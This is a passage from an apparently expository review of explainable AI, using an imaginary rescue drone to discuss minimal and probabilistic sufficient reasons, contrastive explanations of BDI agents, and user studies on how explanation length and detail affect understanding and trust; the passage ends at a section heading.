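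The alternative is to make the items coarser. Kovalerchuk and colleagues suggest grouping conditions and replacing numbers with ordinary words. If an object's length and width are above certain limits and its weight is below another, the explanation can be that it is a large, light object, or that it is like a bucket. The reader has less to take in but no longer knows the limits, so they cannot tell how the system would treat a borderline object.

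### When there are too many reasons

Before take-off, the imaginary drone checks ten systems, each with a main unit and a backup:

*Take off if (main battery OR backup battery) AND (main radio OR backup radio) AND … for all ten pairs.*

Today all twenty units work. A minimal reason for taking off must include one working unit from each pair. Each of the ten pairs offers two choices, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal reasons, each with ten facts. The rule takes a few lines to write down, but the complete list of reasons for one decision would fill a short book.

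Decision trees can behave the same way. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) describes a family of trees with 2*k* − 1 questions in which one case has 2^(*k*−1) minimal reasons. With 21 questions, the case again has 1,024 minimal reasons. Trees trained on real data are usually less extreme, but Izza and colleagues found a path with only ten conditions that had 39 minimal reasons, each two to four conditions long.

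One response is to show only some of the reasons. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) discusses covers, which are selections of reasons that together still express the whole rule without the redundant ones. But a cover can't shorten the take-off list. On a day when exactly one unit in each pair works, only one of the 1,024 reasons applies, so each reason is needed for some day.

Ranking facts by how many reasons they appear in also has problems. In the take-off example, every unit appears in exactly half of the reasons, so they all rank equally. The count is also very hard to compute in general. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) proves that counting the sufficient reasons that contain a given feature is #P-complete even for simple decision trees, so a fast method would solve many other counting problems that have no known fast solution. Checking whether a feature appears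 in any minimal reason is much easier, but many features may pass that test.

It is better to ask what would have had to change for the drone to stay on the ground. Both units in at least one pair would have had to fail. There are only ten pairs, and they contain the same information as the 1,024 reasons. Izza and colleagues use the general result that every minimal reason contains at least one fact from each minimal set of changes. Software can work out either list from the other. A decision tree never has more minimal sets of changes than paths, so the list of changes stays manageable even when the list of reasons does not.

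### Reasons that usually hold

An exact reason must hold in every possible case, including combinations of facts that rarely occur. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, note that this strictness can make exact reasons too large or uninformative to be useful. Researchers have therefore looked for sets of facts that make the decision very likely.

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, define such a set with a threshold δ, a probability between 0 and 1. A set *S* qualifies if:

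*P( f(z) = f(x), given that z agrees with x on S ) ≥ δ*

With δ = 1, this is the exact definition again. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that each of the remaining facts is equally likely to be true or false, independently of the others. The drone's rule has four conditions and therefore 16 combinations, seven of which lead to a descent. Fixing some of this morning's facts changes the proportion:

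| Facts fixed | Chance that the drone descends |
|---|---|
| None | 43.75% |
| Good contrast | 25% |
| Person | 62.5% |
| Mist | 62.5% |
| Mist and person | 75% |
| Person and high confidence | 100% |

An operator who accepts a threshold of 60% could read "there is a person", which is half as long as the exact reason. But "there is mist" also meets the threshold, even though the mist had no effect this morning because contrast was good. This happens because the calculation holds only the mist fixed and lets contrast vary.

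More realistic probabilities would make this worse. Mist usually lowers contrast. If it does so 80% of the time, mist alone raises the chance of a descent to 85%, well above the figure for the person. "There is mist" would then be useful for predicting descents in general, but it would still be a false explanation of this one.

The shortest set that reaches a threshold is also very hard to find. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a set of a given size exists is complete for NP^PP, a class of problems that combine searching with counting. With 50 conditions, the software may have to try about 10¹⁵ sets, and for each one it has to count how many combinations of the other facts give the same decision.

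Sampling mostly solves the counting problem. The software can try a few thousand random combinations, and its estimate will be good enough unless the true probability is very close to the threshold. Choosing the set remains hard because, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a set within a factor of *d*^(1−α) of the shortest, where *d* is the number of inputs and α is any number above zero. A list of every input is at most *d* times as long as the shortest set, so the best possible guarantee is hardly better than listing everything. This is a worst-case result for systems in general, and a method without a guarantee may still do well on a particular system.

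Relaxing the guarantee also breaks the deletion procedure, which works only if fixing another fact never makes the decision less likely. Fixing "good contrast" lowers the drone's chance of descending from 43.75% to 25%. With a threshold of 40%, software that tries to delete mist, person, confidence and contrast in that order ends up with "confidence is high", even though the 43.75% chance with no facts fixed already meets the threshold. Finding a minimal exact reason is easy for decision trees, but Bassan and colleagues report that finding a minimal probabilistic one is NP-hard even for them, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP.

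The difficulty disappears if the question is about the model's decisions in general. Bassan and colleagues prove that when the probability is averaged over all cases, fixing an extra fact never lowers it. Software can then find a minimal set in polynomial time, even for a neural network, if it works from a fixed set of example cases. This could show a developer which inputs a system mostly depends on, but it doesn't answer an operator's question about one descent. For single decisions, *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) calls the exact search unrealistic for classifiers in general. It instead studies simpler kinds of classifier and weaker goals, such as finding a set from which no single fact can be removed.

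### Short accounts of a whole model

A sufficient reason covers one case, but an operator might prefer a short account of the whole system that would let them predict any decision. Rao (2025) proves in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that such an account must be wrong somewhere if it is much simpler than the system.

Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that gives the same output for every input. Let *K(f)* be the complexity of the model and *K(g)* the complexity of the explanation. The theorem states:

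*If K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x*

The constant *c* depends only on the type of computer that runs the programs. The proof is by contradiction. If the explanation agreed with the model on every input, the shortest program for the explanation would also be a program for the model. The model could then be no more complex than the explanation, which contradicts the assumption.

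The drone is too small for the theorem to have much force, since the constant could easily be larger than the whole rule, but it shows the pattern:

| Account of the drone | Combinations it gets wrong, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| The full rule | 0 |
| "It descends when it detects a person with high confidence." | 3 |
| "It descends when it detects a person." | 5 |
| "It never descends." | 7 |

Shortening the argument for a guarantee about a system can likewise weaken the guarantee. Checking all 16 combinations proves that the drone descends in exactly seven of them. A one-step argument that it always descends when a person is detected with high confidence proves only that it descends in at least four.

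Rao's theorem guarantees only that at least one answer will be wrong, and that answer could be for an input that never occurs. Complexity here doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so a network with a billion parameters might compute something fairly simple, in which case a short and perfect account exists. No general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so a designer can't use the theorem to find out how short an accurate account of a particular system could be. The length of a program also doesn't determine how easy it is to read.

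Most importantly for an operator, the theorem applies only to explanations that give an output for every input. "There is a person and confidence is high" does not cover mornings when there is no person, so it can be short and entirely correct. Rao likewise argues that local explanations can be much simpler than global ones and still be accurate where they apply.

### Finding causes by simulating alternatives

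Sufficient reasons work best when a system has few enough conditions to list. A self-driving car in traffic responds to the changing positions and speeds of many other vehicles, so listing everything that would guarantee its decision is impractical. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA, a method that ranks causes by importance so that the explanation can stop after the first one or two.

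In the main example, another vehicle cuts in front of a self-driving car and slows down. The car changes lanes, and a passenger asks why. CEMA goes back to a moment before the lane change and simulates many ways events could have continued from there. The car changes lanes in only some of the simulations.

CEMA compares the two groups to find the purpose of the lane change. If the car reaches its destination sooner on average in the simulations where it changes lanes, saving time is a likely purpose. To find causes in the behaviour of other vehicles, CEMA divides the simulations into periods and describes each period by features such as a vehicle's average acceleration. It then fits a simple statistical model that uses these features to predict whether the car changes lanes, and ranks the features by their weight in the prediction. The passenger learns that changing lanes would save time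 and, after asking why, that the vehicle in front was slower and losing speed.

The ranking follows Quillien and Lucas's psychological theory that people choose causes by imagining alternatives not too different from what happened and picking the factors that most often go together with the outcome. Keeping the alternatives close to what happened also matters for the drone. Across all 16 combinations, mist and the person predict a descent equally well. But if contrast stays good in every alternative, as it probably would over the next few seconds, mist makes no difference, while the person raises the chance of a descent from zero to 50%.

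Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA in simulated driving scenarios for which experts had written explanations. The causes CEMA selected agreed with the experts', even with many other vehicles present, and the results held up when the researchers changed the number of simulations or made the predictions less accurate. They also asked participants to rate both CEMA's explanations and ones written by people. Participants rated CEMA's at least as highly on average, and the explanations increased their trust in self-driving cars.

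The agreement with experts is stronger evidence that CEMA finds the right causes than the ratings and trust scores are. Those scores indicate that people find the explanations acceptable, but a plausible, wrong explanation could also score well. CEMA does not look inside the car's software. It identifies causes from correlations across simulated events, so they are only as good as the simulation, and it gives no guarantee like that of a sufficient reason.

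### Correct lists that mislead

Suppose the contrast drops on the misty hillside while the drone has a person in view with high confidence. Both halves of its rule now hold, so the descent is overdetermined, meaning it has more than one sufficient cause. A common test for a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. The drone would have descended without the person, because of the mist and low contrast, and without the mist, because of the person. None of the four conditions passes the test, so the list of causes is empty.

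The deletion procedure gives an answer, but it depends on the order of deletion. If the software tries deleting the weather first, the operator reads "there is a person and confidence is high". If it tries deleting the detector first, the operator reads "there is mist and contrast is low". Both are minimal sufficient reasons, and either could mislead by itself. An operator who reads about the person, sees a sheep in the picture and marks the detection as false will expect the drone to climb, but it will keep descending because of the mist. The software should therefore check for a second reason before it shows the first, and can add it in a few words, such as "It would also descend because of the mist."

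Other lists mislead by including causes that are real but uninformative. Suppose the designers add a condition that the drone descends only if its battery is above 10%. Every sufficient reason for a descent must now include the battery. The deletion procedure can't remove it, because a low battery would prevent the descent, but the operator learns nothing from a fact that is true on almost every flight. If the rule had thirty such safety conditions, every explanation would list them all, and the operator would struggle to find the person and the confidence score among them.

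Probabilistic reasons can leave out background conditions such as the battery's charge. If the battery is above 10% on 99 flights out of 100, the person and high confidence alone make the descent 99% likely, so with a threshold of 95% the battery can be left out. This works only if the software uses realistic probabilities. If it treats a flat battery and a charged one as equally likely, the chance of descent falls to 50% and the battery stays on the list. A method like CEMA would also leave the battery out if its charge hardly varied between simulations.

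A cause can also be uninformative because of the terms that describe it. The brightness of particular pixels helped produce the detector's score of 0.94, but a mountain-rescue volunteer cannot use a list of pixels. Kovalerchuk and colleagues call an account in terms foreign to the reader's field a "quasi-explanation". They add that a rule in familiar terms may still leave an expert unconvinced. A doctor may be sure that high blood pressure is relevant to heart problems but much less sure about the exact number at which "high" begins.

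Which causes count as background depends on who is asking. On the one flight when the battery falls to 9% and the drone finds a walker but fails to descend, an investigator needs to know about the battery first.

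## Two ways to shorten an explanation and what readers made of them

Researchers can use logic to identify the facts that settled a decision, but to learn which fact a reader would miss if it were left out, they have to show people explanations of different lengths. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, and Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, both did this with software that starts from a complete causal account and shortens it by fixed rules. Blom and colleagues remove whole kinds of information, such as background facts. Winikoff narrows the question from "why did you do that?" to "why did you do that instead of this?"

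### From a proof to a few sentences

Consensus is a reasoning program that combines ship-tracking data with written reports to detect events such as illegal fishing. It uses formal logic and can record every step of inference behind each conclusion in a proof trace. Engineers can use the trace to find faults, but Blom and colleagues consider it too complex for the intelligence operators who have to act on the conclusions.

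Their software turns the trace into an explanation graph with four kinds of node. In one of their invented scenarios, the system concludes that a ship called the Sea Witch is probably fishing illegally:

| Kind of node | Example |
|---|---|
| Told knowledge, which people have given the system | The Sea Witch is in the Norfolk Island Offshore Fishery and is broadcasting a false identity number |
| Background knowledge, which the system already has | The fishery is an exclusive economic zone |
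| Inference rule | A ship that broadcasts a false identity number in such a zone is probably fishing illegally |
| Inferred knowledge | The Sea Witch is probably fishing illegally |

Arrows lead from the facts to the rule that uses them, and from the rule to the conclusion. The software can then make three cuts, which Blom and colleagues adapted from earlier work on making computer proofs readable.

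The first cut, "flatten logic", removes restatements and steps that only join facts with "and". For example, the unabridged explanation of a blizzard forecast states four weather conditions, repeats each after "consequently", and then combines them in three increasingly long sentences, using about 280 words. The shortened version lists the four conditions in one sentence and draws the conclusion in another, using about 40 words.

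"Flatten rules" then removes the inference rules, assuming readers can supply them. In the texts participants read, these rules were footnotes. For example, one was that a blizzard is likely when the ground is cold, humidity is high, winds are strong and snowfall is heavy. Finally, "filter knowledge" removes background facts and joins the arrows on either side of the gap.

The reader should still be able to reach the same conclusion after every cut. This is a looser standard than the guarantee behind a minimal sufficient reason. Cutting the blizzard rule removes the only stated link between the four conditions and a blizzard, so a reader who doesn't already know that link can't infer a blizzard from the forecast.

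### What readers wanted to keep

Blom and colleagues recruited 123 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to play an analyst who uses the system to make a critical decision. They excluded 12 people who gave nonsensical answers or took too little or too much time, leaving 111. Each participant saw six pages from a set of 18 about shipping and weather. Each page showed the system's prediction and, side by side, a shorter and a longer explanation. Participants rated both explanations from 1 to 7 on whether they understood why the system had made the prediction and whether the explanation was detailed enough, satisfying, complete and trustworthy.

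There were nine comparisons, and between 33 and 39 people rated each. In five of them, the two explanations differed by a single cut. The table gives the average rating of the shorter version, then of the longer one:

| What the longer version adds | Understand why | Satisfying | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatements and logical steps | 5.73 → 5.84 | 5.57 → 5.14 | 5.35 → 5.89 |
| Inference rules, with background facts in both versions | 5.35 → 5.97 | 5.09 → 5.74 | 5.12 → 5.94 |
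| Inference rules, with background facts in neither | 5.15 → 6.15 | 4.90 → 6.23 | 4.51 → 6.15 |
| Background facts, with inference rules in both versions | 6.00 → 6.23 | 5.77 → 5.71 | 5.80 → 6.09 |
| Background facts, with inference rules in neither | 5.58 → 6.08 | 5.05 → 5.83 | 4.78 → 5.75 |

Readers mostly preferred more detail, but the unabridged version did little better than the version with only the first cut. Readers did not understand it better, find it more satisfying or trust it more, and 65% said it added nothing helpful. Blom and colleagues report no significant difference on any of the five statements, but their detailed results show that readers rated the unabridged version higher for detail and completeness (p = 0.018 for both). A much longer text can easily seem more complete, even if the extra words only repeat earlier content.

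Removing the inference rules lowered ratings the most. The clearest evidence is in the third row, which combines ratings for two pages, one about a cyclone and one about asthma brought on by thunderstorms. On the cyclone page, the longer version added only a footnote explaining that a category 2 cyclone is likely to cause moderate damage to homes. The two versions of the asthma page differed by almost as little. One short sentence was therefore enough to raise the average rating for completeness by more than a point and a half. The second row is harder to interpret because the software removed the sentence stating the conclusion along with the rule, so some of the lower ratings may have been due to the missing conclusion.

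Blom and colleagues attribute the result to coherence, or how well the causes in an explanation link together. One participant called a fog forecast without its rule "disjointed". The forecast described the sky, moisture and wind but didn't connect them to fog.

Readers were more divided about background facts, probably because the software counted such different things as background. The pages behind the fourth row included some obvious facts. An explanation of a coming heatwave included the fact that 35 degrees is greater than 24 and 25 degrees, and another, about a woman on a yacht, included the facts that she was alive and that the Celtic Sea was not. About 75% of readers said these additions did not help them, and some dismissed the temperature comparison as common sense.

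By contrast, the pages behind the fifth row left out facts that supported the conclusions. For thunderstorm asthma, the software had filtered out the forecast of high humidity, although the system's rule requires high humidity as well as pollen and lightning. For a volcano, it had filtered out the swelling ground and grey steam, which were the evidence for rising magma and increased steam. Readers wanted these facts back. A test for sufficient reasons would have kept the humidity, since the system could not have reached its conclusion without it. Readers had good reason to treat a missing premise differently from a piece of arithmetic, so the mixed ratings do not show that they disagree about background knowledge in general.

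Five people with a defence background then did the same task using only the shipping scenarios. They also tended to rate the fuller version higher, though they complained about repetition and trivial steps. One valued a footnote defining illegal fishing, because the system's definition can apply when no fish are involved; in several scenarios, the Sea Witch is carrying turtles. Most of the experts used the footnotes to confirm what they already thought was obvious. Five people are too few for statistics, but their comments suggest that experts may want to check the rule even when they could have guessed it.

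Blom and colleagues counted a difference as significant at p < 0.1, twice the usual threshold of 0.05. Nine comparisons on five statements make 45 tests, so chance could produce four or five positive results at that level. There is little doubt that keeping the inference rules helped, because the comparisons that restored them to an otherwise similar text had p-values of about 0.01 or lower, but the smaller differences are less certain.

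The side-by-side layout may also have favoured longer explanations, because it showed readers what the shorter version left out, which an operator given only that version might never notice. Participants made no decisions, so the study measured whether they liked the explanations, not whether they could use them to catch a wrong prediction.

### Asking "instead of what?"

People who ask why something happened often have an alternative in mind. An operator who asks why the drone descended may mean "instead of continuing the search" or "instead of returning to base", and the two questions have different answers. A contrastive explanation gives the reasons for one option over the other and leaves out causes common to both.

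Winikoff applies the idea to belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. Programmers describe such an agent's behaviour as a tree, with a goal at the top, ways of achieving it below, and individual actions at the bottom. Conditions on the branches determine which options are open. Because the program already contains goals and conditions, the agent's reasons are fairly easy to extract in everyday terms.

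The main example is an agent that wants coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen if it has a staff card, its own or a colleague's. It can get better coffee from Ann's office if Ann is in, or good but expensive coffee from a shop if it has money. Today Ann is out, both cards are available and the agent has money. It fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen.

To explain why the agent fetched its own card, the software works upwards from that action through the tree and collects three kinds of reason:

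- **Desires** are the goals above the action. The software skips goals that only offer a choice, because "I want kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I want coffee".
- **Beliefs** are the conditions that made the action possible, together with the failed conditions that ruled out other options.
- **Preferences**, which Winikoff calls valuings, explain why the agent passed over options that were available.

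The full answer has six reasons. If the user asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of its colleague's, four of them drop out:

| Reason | Kept? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| It wants kitchen coffee | No | Either card would serve this goal |
| A staff card is available | No | This applies to both cards |
| Ann is not in her office | No | This affects where to get coffee, not which card to use |
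| It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee | No | This also affects only where to get coffee |
| It has its own card | Yes | This made the chosen action possible |
| It prefers using its own card to using a colleague's | Yes | This settled the choice between the cards |

The software finds the lowest point in the tree where the paths to the two actions divide. It drops the goals and conditions above that point, because they apply to both actions, and keeps the reasons for the choice made there and for anything below it. It also drops the conditions for earlier actions. Winikoff argues that someone who asks about one action has implicitly accepted the ones before it.

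The two remaining reasons would not guarantee the action by themselves. If Ann had been in, the agent might have gone to her office and never needed a card. A contrastive explanation can be shorter than any sufficient reason because it leaves out everything the two options share.

How much shorter the explanation gets depends mostly on which alternative the user names in the question. If the user asks why the agent fetched its card instead of going to the shop, the same procedure keeps all six reasons, because those paths divide at the top of the tree. If the user doesn't name an alternative, the software works out every alternative the agent could have taken at that point and includes any reason relevant to at least one of them. In the coffee example, this again gives all six.

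Winikoff measured the saving on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Each had at least 20 nodes and up to five levels, in proportions based on an existing tree for a pancake-making robot. For every action and every possible alternative, the software compared the lengths of the full and contrastive answers. Once the full answer had more than about ten reasons, the median contrastive answer stopped growing, so the saving grew as full answers got longer. Contrastive answers were also much shorter for two trees from a programming competition, one for a lift controller and one for a logistics system.

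This result is useful for large systems, where full answers quickly become too long. But the median answer can be short even when answers about choices near the top of a tree are long. Those choices, such as whether to continue a search, may be the ones an operator most wants explained.

### Six scenarios with a robot and a drone

Winikoff then ran an online trial with 161 responses. Thirty people failed at least one of two attention checks, and another 27 gave inconsistent answers about trust, which left 104. Three groups of roughly equal size received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Everyone read three scenarios about a pancake robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. At the end, all participants saw the full and contrastive versions for all six scenarios and chose between them.

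| Action | Contrastive answer | Reasons, full → contrastive | Version preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot takes ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients are at home | 5 → 1 | Contrastive |
| Robot mixes by hand | It has no mixer | 3 → 1 | Contrastive |
| Robot flips the pancake with a spatula | It has a spatula | 4 → 1 | Full |
| Drone flies towards the charging station | It was not at the charging station | 4 → 1 | Full |
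| Drone hands over supplies | It is with the responder and holding supplies that it has not yet delivered | 7 → 3 | No clear preference |
| Drone flies towards the depot | It is not holding the supplies and is not at the depot | 7 → 2 | Opinion split |

Length does not explain these preferences. People had no clear preference between the two longest full answers and their contrastive counterparts, yet they preferred two full answers with only four reasons to contrastive answers with one.

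The pattern was clearer for trust, which was higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones. On a five-point scale, the median for the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones (p = 0.009). For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17 (p = 0.042). The group without explanations had medians of 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone, and did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. Neither kind of explanation therefore clearly increased trust compared with giving none. People who trusted technology in general tended to trust both systems more, with correlations of 0.52 for the robot and 0.38 for the drone.

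In the spatula and charging scenarios, people who had read full explanations were also less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who had received no explanation. Contrastive explanations produced more confidence than full ones in the first two pancake scenarios. Contrastive explanations strengthened people's belief that they understood the system in only one of the six scenarios, and that result (p = 0.041) could easily be chance. The groups did not differ in how they rated the quality of the explanations or in whether they found the level of detail too low, too high or about right.

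Participants who received seven reasons and those who received two did not differ in how they judged the amount of detail. People who see only one version of an explanation have no standard for how long it should be. Asking users whether an explanation has the right amount of detail may therefore tell a designer very little, even if the amount affects their trust.

Winikoff speculates that explanations that are too long or complex reduce trust and confidence. The drone scenarios have another possible cause. In the last two, the drone has accepted a request to deliver supplies, but the full explanation mentions a task to guide the first responder, which the contrastive explanation leaves out. Readers of the full version may have lost some trust because this reason didn't fit the situation, so length may not have been the only problem. This would not account for the result with the pancake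 robot.

The systems also behaved correctly throughout, so higher trust was appropriate. But the trial can't show whether contrastive explanations would help an operator notice a mistake. Later experiments on trust and reliance test this more directly.

### The wrong alternative

A contrastive explanation answers one question, and it can fail badly if the reader had another in mind. In the spatula scenario, the robot uses a spatula to flip a pancake whose first side is ready. The software compared this with flipping the pancake by throwing it, so its explanation was "I have a spatula". It left out that the first side was ready, because that was a reason to flip the pancake by either method. But a reader may well have wondered why the robot flipped the pancake then instead of waiting, and the missing fact answers that question. Winikoff suggests this as a plausible reason why people preferred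 the full version.

The charging scenario seems to have the same fault. The drone has accepted a request to guide a responder, but its battery is low, so it flies to a charging station. An operator would ask why it isn't guiding the responder. The software instead explained why the drone was flying to the station and not already charging, which was that it hadn't arrived yet. This is true, but it leaves out the low battery because that was a reason for both actions. In both scenarios, the logic worked as designed but removed the fact the reader needed.

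Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative themselves. This should prevent the worst mismatches, as long as users know what else the system could have done. An operator who has never seen the drone's tree may not know that the drone could have marked a location and flown on, and so can't ask why it didn't.

### Do people prefer simple explanations?

Psychologists have found evidence for both answers. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to choose the most satisfying explanation for an imaginary alien's two symptoms. One disease could cause both, or two diseases could cause one each. When students were not told how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease.

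Lombrozo then tested whether this preference was simply a judgment about probability, since having two diseases is usually less likely than having one. She told another 144 students how common each disease was, and compared their choices with those of an ideal reasoner who chooses each explanation in proportion to its probability. The students chose as though the odds in favor of the single disease were four times their true value. When the pair of diseases was twice as likely, for example, they treated odds of 1 to 2 for the single disease as 4 to 2. Even when the pair was ten times as likely, more than a third chose the single disease.

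In other experiments, people preferred more complex explanations. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* (Lim and Oppenheimer, 2020) describes one that used real questions, such as why China's population had not fallen after 35 years of the one-child policy. People preferred an answer that combined two explanations to either explanation alone. Lim and Oppenheimer propose that people want an explanation to be as complex as the event. In their third study, 523 people rated explanations of a baseball team's bad seasons or a university's good year, with the event described by either one detail or three. Satisfaction rose by 0.24 points per unit of explanation complexity for the simple events and by 0.52 for the complex ones. So people matched complexity to some extent, but they preferred more complex explanations even for simple events.

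Nearly all the explanations in that study gave one or two causes, and the ones that seemed more complex described those causes in greater depth without adding more. A reader who wants "more detail" may therefore want a change in granularity, meaning a fuller account of the same cause rather than a longer list of causes.

A difference in the task accounts for much of the conflict. Lombrozo asked students which of several rival explanations was the most satisfying, without telling them which diseases the alien had. Every extra disease was one more thing that had to be true, so adding it made the explanation less probable. For people who read about the Sea Witch, both explanations on a page came from the same proof, so they were not rivals. Including the humidity forecast in the asthma explanation did not make the rest any less likely. A preference for fewer causes when the real ones are unknown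 does not justify leaving out causes that the system is known to have used. *Inside Ockham's Razor* likewise notes that the studies in which people favour complexity typically use different tasks and materials.

*Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation* offers a theory that fits this division. It proposes that people use simplicity as a clue to how probable an explanation was to begin with, and complexity as a clue to how well it fits the evidence. When people already accept that every item is true, only complexity still matters much to their judgment.

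How researchers count causes also matters. Blom and colleagues count every cause in the explanation, but Pacer and Lombrozo found that people care about the number left unexplained. In an explanation graph, these are the told and background facts. Flattening the logic and removing the inference rules takes out only what lies between those facts and the conclusion. This makes the explanation shorter but, by the measure people seem to use, no simpler, and it removes the links that made sense of the facts.

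Those links may change what readers want. In five experiments, Zemla et al. (2023) found that people's preference for simple explanations was weaker when the explanations included mechanisms, which describe how a cause produces its effect. An inference rule is not always a mechanism. The cyclone footnote, for example, connects the cause to the effect without explaining how wind damages a house, and readers valued it highly.

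The findings on repetition and obvious facts fit less easily with other research. Blom and colleagues note that people in earlier experiments did not object to causally irrelevant details, whereas their own readers objected to common-sense facts that were part of the system's reasoning. They suggest that the results may differ because the extra information was related to the outcome in their study but not in the earlier ones. They leave the question of why people would mind related facts more to future work. One possibility is that an irrelevant detail at least tells the reader something new about the event, while the fact that 35 is greater than 25 does not. *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* suggests another, that people prefer explanations that are easy to process, however many causes they contain. The unabridged blizzard explanation had the same four weather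 conditions as the shorter one but was far more work to read.

The experiments are more useful for deciding what to keep in an explanation than for deciding how long it should be. Readers missed facts that answered their question, and rules that connected those facts to the outcome, when they were left out, but they did not miss restatements. For the drone on the misty hillside, "there is a person and confidence is high" answers an operator who expected the search to continue. An operator who doesn't know what the drone does when it finds somebody also needs to be told that it descends whenever it detects a person with high confidence. Neither study tested an explanation that both addressed the alternative the reader had in mind and kept the rule.

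## How much detail readers can understand

Blom and colleagues asked readers whether they understood a prediction, and Winikoff asked whether they understood an agent, but neither tested this with a task. Researchers who have used such tasks, mostly without a time limit, find that people can follow fairly long explanations and mainly need more time for them. However, people who follow an explanation may still miss the system's mistakes, and some people get worse at noticing them when they can see how the system works.

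### Ways to test understanding

Most experiments ask people to predict the system's output or to answer "what if" questions, as in Lage and colleagues' simulation and counterfactual tasks. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) instead asked people to find a change to the case that would produce a different answer. Someone whose loan application is rejected needs to be able to do this.

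In other experiments, the system makes a mistake and researchers measure whether people correct it. To do so, people need knowledge that the explanation does not contain, such as that the "person" the drone detected is a sheep. Researchers can also ask people to describe how the system works and compare their answers with how it actually works. All these tests require the researchers to know exactly what the system does, which is one reason so many experiments use invented or very simple systems.

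### Longer explanations mostly cost time

In the experiments with alien foods and medicines, the rules stayed on the screen while people answered. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* tested only verification, in which people check a recommendation against the rules. It recruited 600 people through Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of 452, leaving out almost everyone else for failing practice questions. The following year, Lage and colleagues added prediction and "what if" questions, recruited 900 people and analysed 367. Both studies varied the length of the rules from two to ten lines and included up to five new concepts. The table gives the extra seconds that people needed for a correct answer, first for foods and then for medicines:

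| Addition to the explanation | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 and 3.3 | 1.0 and 1.2 |
| One more term in the outcome of each line | 1.3 and 1.7 | 1.6 and 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 and 4.6 | 5.9 and 6.0 |
| One more repetition of each condition | 2.4 and 2.1 | 0.9 and 1.9 |

Lengthening the explanation from two lines to ten added almost half a minute in the first study but less than ten seconds in the second, so these figures don't reliably predict how long an operator would take. The large delay caused by new concepts was more consistent across the studies. Repeated conditions slowed readers only a little, although Lage and colleagues note that designers of such rules have worked hard to avoid them.

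Accuracy changed much less, and in the 2019 study no change to the explanation had a significant effect on it. In the 2018 study, people who read about medicines made more mistakes as the rules got longer, but fewer as the number of new concepts rose. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* suggests that some kinds of complexity make people slow down and think more carefully.

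The type of question affected readers' performance more than the explanation did. In the 2019 experiments on length, which covered medicines and foods, the odds of answering a "what if" question correctly were about a quarter of the odds of making a correct prediction for medicines, and less than a fifth for foods. The gap is large, especially since a guess at a "what if" question had an even chance of being right. "What if" questions also took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer. An operator who can predict the drone's next move from an explanation may still be wrong about what would have prevented that move.

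These results probably overstate how well people read rules. The analysis in the 2019 study left out more than half the recruits, so the results describe people who could already do the task. The researchers also told participants to put accuracy before speed, and accuracy was much lower in pilot studies with time limits. Ten lines is also short compared with the 40-condition paths that Izza and colleagues found in decision trees.

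Bin Rawshan and colleagues confirmed in 2026 that "what if" questions are harder. They gave 340 people explanations of a small neural network that used six attributes either to grade wine or to sort mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Some people saw a decision tree, some saw weights showing how much each attribute counted, and others saw both in turn. Weights helped most with wine, where the attributes had fairly simple additive effects, and the tree helped most with mushrooms.

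In the trials where people had to work from memory, those who had learned the decision tree predicted the network's answers significantly less accurately than when they could see it, but those who had learned weights did not show the same loss. The high accuracy in the alien experiments may therefore depend on people being able to see the rules. Operators who learn a system's rules in training and apply them from memory months later have a harder task.

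### A visible model and an overlooked mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people make better use of a model if it is simple and they can see how it works. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up weighted features. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. Some people had a model that used only two of the facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others had one that used all eight. Some could see the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others could not.

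In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve more. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. Seeing the model's weights helped people predict its output only when the model was small. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted best, while those who saw the weights of the eight-feature model did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights.

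People who were better at predicting the model's output did not use the model better. On ordinary apartments, people who could see how a two-feature model worked followed it no more closely than people given an eight-feature model whose workings were hidden. Both groups would have done better, on average, to accept the model's price unchanged.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model ignores the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so its price was much too high. With $350,000 per bathroom on the screen, the reason is easy to find, and one might expect people who could see the weights to correct the price more. They corrected it less. The later experiments tried to find out why:

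| Experiment | People | Change from the first experiment | Did seeing the weights make people correct the price less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high, close to the US median | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they knew about the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | People did not guess the model's prediction, and half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no with it |

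### Was it information overload?

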